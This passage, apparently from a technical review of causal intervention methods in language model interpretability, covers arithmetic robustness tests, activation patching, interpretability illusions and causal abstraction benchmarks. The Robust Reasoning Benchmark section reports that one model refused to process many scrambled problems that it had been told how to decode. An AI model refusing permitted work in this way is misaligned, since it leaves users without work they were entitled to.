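The relative change in confidence tends to be larger for edits that change the answer than for edits that don't. When the answer stays the same, the two terms in the formula have opposite signs and mostly cancel. In the example, the probability of 25 fell by a factor of 1.5, which gave a value of 0.08. If an edit changed the answer to 26, and the probability of 25 fell and that of 26 rose by this same factor, the value would be ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, six times as large. Total effects can therefore be much larger than direct effects partly because of the formula.

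### Changing the story

The researchers also varied the template. To measure the direct effect of the surface text, they replaced one story with another that required the same operation on the same numbers. In one example, the original story was about a shop that orders 6 cases of 17 T-shirts, and the replacement was about 17 friends on a ride that costs 6 tickets each. The answer to both is 102. To measure the total effect of the template, they used a replacement story that required a different operation, such as 23 + 6 instead of 23 − 6.

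The effect of the operation alone is harder to measure, because a researcher can't turn a subtraction into an addition without changing the wording. Stolfo and colleagues compared the effect of changing the whole template with that of changing only the surface text. If changing the whole template has a much larger effect, the model probably responds to the operation.

### Thirteen GPT models

The problems came from three existing collections. The researchers rewrote the questions as statements so that the next word would be the answer, which gave them 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three. All numbers and answers were whole numbers up to 300, which most of the models represent as single tokens. The researchers generated 500 pairs of problems per template and effect for most models, and 20 for the largest models.

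They tested thirteen models: five sizes of GPT-2, four open models of up to 20 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, and four versions of GPT-3. All are now obsolete, so the results provide little evidence about current models.

The small GPT-2 models hardly responded to changes in the problem. In the larger models, the total effect of the operands on confidence was about 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J and about 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX. But their predictions changed almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The unequal treatment in the formula may explain some of this contrast. A model can also make the correct answer much more probable without making it the most probable one.

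GPT-3 Davinci-003, a version trained to follow instructions, did much better. On problems with two operands, its prediction changed in only 17 percent of cases when the operands changed but the correct answer stayed the same (the direct effect). The paper reports that the total effect was 84 percentage points higher, so the prediction must have changed almost every time the operands varied freely. With three operands, the direct effect rose to 87 percent. The total effect cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gap shrank to at most 13 percentage points.

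Much of this rise may reflect lower accuracy. Suppose a model solves each version of a problem with probability a, independently of the other version, and never gives the same wrong answer to both. Its prediction then stays the same with probability a², so the direct effect is 1 − a². A direct effect of 0.17 corresponds to an a of about 0.91, and a direct effect of 0.87 to about 0.36. A model that often miscalculates will therefore seem sensitive to irrelevant changes even if it ignores them.

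The models also had to give the answer as the next token, without writing out any steps. This makes the three-operand problems especially hard, because the model has to do two operations at once.

In these experiments, OpenAI's software returned at most the 100 most probable tokens for GPT-3. If the correct answer was missing from this list before or after an answer-preserving edit, the researchers excluded that pair of problems from the confidence measure. This removes cases in which the edit made the correct answer very improbable, so it probably makes GPT-3 look more robust on that measure than it was. The measure of change in prediction does not have this problem.

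Size and training are hard to separate in these results, so Stolfo and colleagues also tested three sizes of LLaMA, along with Alpaca, which is the smallest LLaMA with additional training on instructions. The gap between total and direct effects on predictions grew with size. It was 9.0 percent in the smallest model, and the additional training raised it only to 9.5 percent. Alpaca's instructions covered tasks like writing emails, so other instruction training might still help.

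### Testing the framework

Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect does not give an indirect effect through the correct answer, in the sense used in mediation studies. To measure that indirect effect, a researcher would have to keep 12 and 13 in the problem and set the answer to 26, which is arithmetically impossible. The correct answer is also not a component of the model, so researchers cannot intervene on it separately.

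Subtracting one average from the other also fails because the change in prediction can only be 0 or 1 for each pair. If an edit would change the prediction even when the answer stays the same, changing the answer as well cannot raise the effect above 1, so the difference is zero. The two averages also use operands of different sizes. Two positive whole numbers that add up to 25 are both below 25, while freely chosen operands can be in the hundreds. A fairer comparison would pair edits of similar size, such as 10 + 15 and 10 + 16.

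A direct effect of the operands doesn't have to come from a misleading association either. Suppose a model adds numbers digit by digit but forgets to carry. It gets 12 + 13 right and 17 + 8 wrong, although both equal 25. Under the framework, this is an unwanted direct influence of the operands, even though the model is following a real procedure with a mistake in it.

The estimate for surface text covers only the templates in the collections, because nobody can list every way to tell a story. Switching from a template about T-shirts to one about a ride changes the topic, sentence structure and length at once, so a model that fails after this change might still handle a simple paraphrase.

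Stolfo and colleagues list as a key limitation that some of the problems may have been in the models' training data. New operands make a model less likely to repeat a memorised answer, but the stories may still be familiar. If one story in a pair is more familiar than the other, familiarity is confounded with surface text. As a check, the researchers removed the questions from the problems. The total and direct effects became about equal, so the models' sensitivity did not come from the rest of the template alone.

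### Perturbation tests in 2026

GSM-Symbolic, a widely used recent test, consists of 100 grade-school problems, each with 50 variants that use new names and numbers. Its designers tested 25 models, found lower accuracy on the variants, and concluded that the models could not genuinely reason.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open models. Because variants of the same problem are not independent evidence, they used a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between the 100 problems. Only eight of the 20 language models showed a significant difference. They also found that number size was a confounder, because the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. When they controlled for it, half of the remaining differences were no longer significant. GSM-Symbolic changes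 the surface text, the operands and the answer together, and a causal graph helps to avoid confusing their effects.

Newer models lose little accuracy under such changes. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively cheap model, on 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy was 97.9 percent on the original problems and 96.6 percent on the modified ones. The change turned 18 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones. All the original problems came from the same 100 templates, so a few difficult templates could account for the whole difference.

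*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests of increasing severity. The tests included paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant sentences and instructions that conflict with the task. The stronger of the four models mostly withstood changes to wording and format. All four fell below 80 percent of their normal accuracy when the instructions conflicted. They also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, which they tended to solve instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible.

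The result for conflicting instructions is harder to interpret than the one for paraphrases, because Golsefid counts the original answer as correct even when an added sentence tells the model to disregard the task. A model that follows the added sentence is therefore marked wrong, though it may be able to do the arithmetic.

Models still differ when the problems are harder and the edits stranger. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 reversible ways, for example by reversing the word order, and in nearly every case told the models how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 percent for an open Qwen3 model and 53 percent for a small Nemotron model. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts, whereas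 Qwen3 and Nemotron tried to solve the problems and failed. Accuracy alone would not distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt.

None of these studies calculates the direct and total effects that Stolfo and colleagues defined, but they show that Davinci-003's brittleness is a poor guide to what models can do when allowed to reason before answering.

### What outputs can establish about internals

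*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), a thesis by one of the framework's developers, classifies the framework as behavioural interpretability, which changes a model's inputs and observes its outputs. Intrinsic interpretability examines and changes the model's internal states.

Behavioural effects are causal effects. If replacing 13 with 14 changes the model's answer, the replacement caused the change, whatever happened in between. Behavioural effects can also rule out explanations of what happens inside the model. A model that solves problems with thousands of new combinations of numbers can't be relying only on memorised answers. If a model gives different answers for 12 + 13 and 10 + 15, it has no procedure that reliably adds both pairs.

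Behavioural tests cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs. One model might add the tens and units separately, while another might combine a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. If both models always answered correctly, their direct and total effects would be identical. In most syntactic structures, GPT-2 and XLNet responded about equally strongly to grammatical number, but the effects were distributed differently across their layers.

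### Following the numbers through GPT-J

In a follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) describe the earlier framework as limited to behaviour. They used the same kind of paired problems to study components inside GPT-J and three other models. As in the earlier mediation studies, they copied activations from one run into another, in this case the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at one word. They took the activations from a run on "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and put them into a run on a problem with different operands. They measured how far this moved the probabilities from the second problem's answer towards the first's, then repeated the experiment with a second problem that has the same answer as the first, such as 14 + 18.

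A component that carries the operands should have an effect in both versions of the experiment, because the operands differ in both. A component that carries only the result should have an effect when the results differ but not when both are 32.

In GPT-J, the early feed-forward layers had large effects at the operands. At the last word, attention had its largest effects in the middle layers, and the feed-forward layers had large effects around layer 20. The effect of attention peaked at layer 13 whether or not the results differed, which suggests that attention carries the operands. The effects of the later feed-forward layers fell sharply when the results were equal, which suggests that these layers add information about the result.

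To compare models, Stolfo and colleagues added up ln(1 + indirect effect) over all feed-forward layers and words, then calculated the share that came from layers in the second half of the network at the last word.

| Model | Results differ | Results are equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
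| Goat (LLaMA trained further on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The pattern is consistent, but the contrast may be exaggerated. The indirect effect uses the same kind of formula as the relative change in confidence, so small effects shrink more than large ones when the two results are equal. This could lower the late layers' share even if their role stayed the same. Stolfo and colleagues report that a measure based on log probabilities led to the same conclusions.

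Comparing layers at the last word gives a better argument. The largest feed-forward effects were in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, and in layers 14 to 18 when they were equal. For a single pair of problems, if two layers move the probabilities in the same way, the formula does not change which has the larger effect, so it is unlikely to have caused this shift. But the experiment doesn't prove that layers 19 and 20 contain the complete sum, because a component that carried only the sum's last digit would also lose its effect when the results were equal.

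The late layers were much less important in two tasks that require no calculation. They accounted for 8.7 percent of the effect when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2 percent when it answered factual questions. The researchers also compared the 400 most influential of the 4,096 neurons in layer 19 across tasks. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50 percent of them. Arithmetic shared 22 to 23 percent with repeating a number, and no more than the 9.8 percent expected by chance with factual questions. So the late layers do not simply respond whenever the answer is a number.

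### Joining the two kinds of evidence

The paired problems let researchers connect behavioural tests with mediation analysis. If an edit changes the operands but keeps the answer, researchers can measure the output to test the model's robustness, or measure a component to separate the effect of the operands from that of the result.

Problems with three operands are a partial example. At first, Pythia 2.8B's late feed-forward layers at the last word accounted for 13.5 percent of the effect on such problems. After further training on a small set of them, the model solved about 40 percent, and those layers' share of the effect rose to 24.7 percent. The change in behaviour came with a change in the components that carry the result. This does not explain why Davinci-003 had trouble with three operands, because nobody outside OpenAI could intervene on its activations.

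Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, applied both kinds of test to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They first scored how well the models set up the right expression, such as 12 + 13, separately from how well they calculated its value. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, calculation was by far the greater obstacle. Letting them write it out helped mainly with calculation and did little for setting up the expression.

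They then copied activations between problems and found that the models represented the expression before they calculated the result. This order resembles the path that Stolfo and colleagues had assumed people follow, and the behavioural framework alone could not have shown that a model follows it. If Davinci-003 worked in a similar way, its unstable answers to three-operand problems may have come from calculating two steps at once rather than from being misled by irrelevant features.

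## What the cases share, where they differ and what can mislead them all

Each of the seven studies in this table changed one thing, let the rest of the computation run and measured the output. In the last column, "ground truth" means independent knowledge of what the study tried to estimate or locate.

| Study | What changed | Changed to | Held fixed | Outcome | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
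| Vig and colleagues (gender bias) | a neuron, or a head's attention weights | its value for another noun or pronoun | the prefix | proportional change in the ratio of two continuations | none |
| Finlayson and colleagues (agreement) | a neuron | its value for a subject of the other number | the prefix | proportional change in the ratio of two verb forms | none |
| Elazar and colleagues (part of speech) | every word's representation | the same vector without the property | the sentence | accuracy at predicting words | none |
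| Ravfogel and colleagues (relative clauses) | the masked word's representation | a vector marked "inside" or "outside" the clause | the sentence and the rest of the vector | the wrong verb's share of the probability | none |
| Feder and colleagues (concepts) | the encoder's weights | weights retrained to forget a concept | the text and, as far as possible, a related concept | distance between label probabilities | edited texts, for three of four concepts |
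| Meng and colleagues (facts) | one weight matrix | a matrix that produces a new answer | the prompt and all other weights | how often the new answer becomes more probable | none for where the model stores a fact |
| Stolfo and colleagues (word problems) | the numbers or the wording | a version with the same answer or a new one | the rest of the problem | change in prediction or confidence | the correct answer |

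### Why the effect sizes are not comparable

The cases measure outcomes in different units, and the choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two interventions. Suppose a model chooses between two verbs. One intervention lowers the correct verb's probability from 0.80 to 0.60, and another, in a different sentence, lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45. The first has the larger effect on probability, but the second has the larger effect on accuracy because only it makes the model prefer the wrong verb.

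| Measure | 0.80 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional change in the ratio of wrong to right | 1.67 | 0.49 |
| Change in the wrong verb's share | 20 points | 10 points |
| Sum of the differences in probability | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Right answers lost | 0 | 1 |

The first intervention has the larger effect by three measures, but only the second changes the model's answer.

The interventions also differ in size. Finlayson and colleagues changed one neuron at a time, while Elazar and colleagues removed 585 of 768 directions to delete information about fine-grained part of speech. A fair comparison needs the same model, inputs and measure, as in the 2025 rerun of amnesic probing, which tested three removal methods on the same task.

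### Activations the model never produces

An activation copied from a real run may never naturally occur with the activations around it. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging single neurons between natural representations will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural representations fill a box whose sides line up with the neurons. The neuron experiments on gender and agreement therefore carry this risk, even though every inserted value came from a real sentence. In trained models, three common methods moved representations away from their natural distribution, including distributed alignment search, which Boguraev and colleagues used to train directions for number.

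Some of these departures are harmless. If a layer multiplies its input **h** by a matrix W, adding a vector **v** with W**v** = 0 does not change the result, because W(**h** + **v**) = W**h**. For example, adding 5 to both a and b does not change the output of a layer that computes a − b. The change would still mislead a researcher who wanted to know what a contributes by itself. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that the harm depends on the claim the researcher wants to test.

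One way to test whether an effect comes from general disruption is to disturb a nearby position by a similar amount. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this in a study of how Gemma 3 arrives at the confidence it states in words. Inserting activations at the position under test recovered 24.3 percent of the change in confidence, while inserting them at the next position recovered none (−1.4 percent). The representations at both positions were equally similar to their originals beforehand, and the interventions moved them by comparable amounts. This is good evidence against general disruption, but the intervention could still have acted through an unnatural pathway specific to the tested position.

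Liu and Chen, who planted such pathways in language models, propose a test for them. After an intervention, they force each later neuron to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference disappears. In models with planted pathways, the test caught 80 to 94 percent of the successes that depended on neurons leaving their normal range. It caught at most 2.6 percent when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

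### Components that compensate

When other components of a language model compensate for a removed one, the removed component looks less important than it is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites experiments by McGrath and colleagues in which removing one component activated later ones that are normally inactive.

Suppose component A adds 3 to the right verb's score. Component B normally adds nothing, but adds 2 when A is missing.

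| Intervention | Score from A and B |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Remove A | 2 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original value | 0 |

Removing A lowers the score by only 1, which makes A's contribution look a third of its actual size. Removing A while holding B at its original value lowers the score by 3, which is A's full contribution. In mediation analysis, −1 is the total effect of removing A, and −3 is the direct effect, with B as the mediator.

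Holding B fixed while removing A may put the model in a state that it never otherwise produces. It also requires researchers to know where the backup is. They could instead remove A and B together, but they would still need to know this. A small effect after a removal is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Liu and Chen's test has the same weakness, because later components may compensate for the limits it places on neurons.

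### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe how an intervention on a direction can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x:

**h** = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the input x to the output. The first also contains x, but its outgoing weight is 0. The second could affect the output, but its activation is always 0, so it is called dormant.

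Suppose we now intervene only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third neuron unchanged. With an input of 1, **h** is (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5, it is (5, 0, 5). Replacing the first vector's component along this direction with the second's gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, although the third neuron still has the value 1. The intervention used the difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is otherwise dormant.

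They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small with sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with a phrase like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should predict "Mary", and it uses the order of the two names to do so. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents this order, both inside a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and in the representation that leaves that layer. The table shows how far each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, where 100 percent means that the average preference is gone.

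| What the researchers replaced | Preference lost | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the representation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 127.5% | 63.1% |

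Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the effect inside the feed-forward layer, but most of the effect in the representation remained.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, point out in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that it is normal for a direction in a representation to overlap with what the next matrix ignores. They also apply the test, which drops the ignored part, to h₃ in the small network, a direction everyone agrees is genuine. The output changes from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

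That calculation uses a shortened vector, but Makelov and colleagues define the intervention with vectors of length 1. With length 1, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore cannot distinguish h₃ from the misleading direction in the small example, so the example does not add support to the evidence from GPT-2.

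There, Wu and colleagues count reversing 4.2 percent of the answers as finding nothing. They warn that log-odds can shift greatly without changing an answer. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves, but the model still gives the right name. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three with effects of this size would reverse the answer. The shift is real, but replacing the entire layer did not produce it, so it is poor evidence that the layer normally carries the order of the names.

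Liu and Chen's planted pathways show how readily a search can find such a route. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81 to 100 percent of distributed alignment search's successes ran mainly through pathways that push neurons outside their normal range. For agreement in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was strong, the share was at most about 7 percent. A penalty on unnatural later activations cut the share for GPT-2 on the pronoun task from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent. Because the pathways were planted, these figures don't measure how often real models have them.

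Methods that search for an effect on the output are the most likely to be misled by dormant pathways. ROME is one of these methods. Makelov and colleagues show that an intervention along one direction corresponds approximately to a rank-one edit, the kind ROME makes, so a dormant pathway would explain why ROME can change facts in layers that do not seem to store them. AlterRep is less likely to be misled because its classifiers learn only about clause boundaries.

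### When a simple causal model describes a network

A list of effects does not explain how a model solves a task. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks since 2020, is the main attempt to define when such an explanation is right. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether corresponding interventions on the two have the same result.

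*MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. Its causal model adds the units, stores whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens.

1. Run the causal model on 17 + 25. The units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it again with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0. The answer is now 32.
3. Run the language model on 17 + 25, but replace the part that supposedly stores the carry with its value from 30 + 47.
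4. Check whether the language model also answers 32.

This exchange is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network and the causal model give the same answer. This test is stricter than checking whether a component has an effect, because the network must produce the particular wrong answer that the causal model gives. At 100 percent accuracy, the causal model correctly predicts the network's behaviour under every intervention the researcher tried.

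The carry model only partly describes real language models. The best layer reached 65 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, and no method exceeded 44 percent in Gemma 2 2B. The models may use another procedure, or may store the carry in a way these methods miss.

### Several explanations for the same interventions

Even a perfect score does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by computing whether at least one input is true and whether they are not both true, or by separately detecting "only the first" and "only the second".

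The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

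The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once. Language models perform many tasks, which may also reduce the number of explanations, but nobody can check by listing every circuit in GPT-2. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so researchers have few chances to tell explanations apart. Still, the agreement studies had a similar problem, since their results were consistent with either one mechanism or two.

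Someone who wants only to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. But reliable prediction or control isn't enough to show which procedure the model follows.

Matching variables to activations more flexibly makes the problem worse. Distributed alignment search rotates the representation and assigns some of the new coordinates to a variable, so it assumes that the variable lies along straight directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and proves that, under fairly realistic conditions, any algorithm for a task can then match any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different representations and that, for every output, each layer has some representation that produces it. A map that can tell all inputs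 apart can in effect memorise which change each one needs.

They also trained such maps on Pythia models, using sentences about two people like those used for GPT-2. The maps reached near-perfect accuracy in models with random weights and in models too small to have learned the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

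The strongest reply is that, in the same experiments, the non-linear maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. A perfect map exists but need not generalise, and a researcher can test whether it does. Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. This supports linear maps as a default, although researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case.

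### Which methods work best

MIB compares methods on the same models, inputs and measures. Its first part ranks ways to find circuits. For a circuit C in a network N, with m as the difference between the scores of two answers,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit separates the answers as strongly as the full network. The benchmark averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better. It also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit. There the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one outside it, and 0.5 is chance.

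| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Effect estimated from gradients in several steps | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Search over all connections at once | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The second row applies the procedure of Vig and Finlayson to connections. It works very well in GPT-2 but poorly in Qwen, and ranks the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor results may arise because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because separate effects may not predict joint ones. The results don't show which reason matters more. The joint search did well throughout, but the gradient estimates, which also treat connections separately, did better on two of the three tests.

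The second part of the benchmark tests ways to locate a causal variable. Distributed alignment search did best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. For the carry variable in Gemma, however, a learned selection of neurons reached 43 percent, while distributed alignment search reached only 35 percent.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how other teams improved on these scores. One team averaged the rankings from several methods and found circuits that favoured the right answer more strongly. Another discarded connections whose effect was positive in some examples and negative in others. In several tests, its circuits were at least as close to the full model as those from a simpler method, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 they scored 0.45, far worse than the simpler method's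 0.09.

One team located variables better by using non-linear maps. Given the Pythia results, this gain needs a comparison with a random-weight network before it counts as progress. However, the benchmark's hidden test set uses new names for the task about two people, which makes memorisation harder in that task.

The tasks do not include agreement or gender bias, so the rankings may not apply to either. The tasks also test only where something happens in a model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for the next step, explaining what each component of a known circuit does. According to the paper, there is still no reliable answer key for naturally trained models.

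### What to look for in a new study

A random control should match the method. If a study removes 45 directions, the control should remove 45 independent random ones. If a study trains a map or searches for a direction, it should also repeat that training or search on a network with random weights, because random directions alone don't show what the training or search can achieve.

Test inputs should contain new words, not just new combinations of familiar ones. Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction could insert the second answer whatever facts the model has stored.

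It helps if a study reports both how often an intervention changes the model's answer and how far it moves the log-odds. If the log-odds move a lot but few answers change, the part of the model intervened on may be one of many that contribute to the answer. Many answers may also change only because the competing answers had similar probabilities before the intervention.

Researchers who select components one at a time should also test them together, ideally in both directions, for the reason the OR and AND gates illustrated.

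Finally, researchers should predict in advance which outputs will rise or fall and which inputs will show no change, as in the relative-clause study. An intervention that activates a dormant pathway could still produce the predicted changes, so researchers who searched for the direction they intervene on should also check whether the effect remains when later neurons stay within their normal range.
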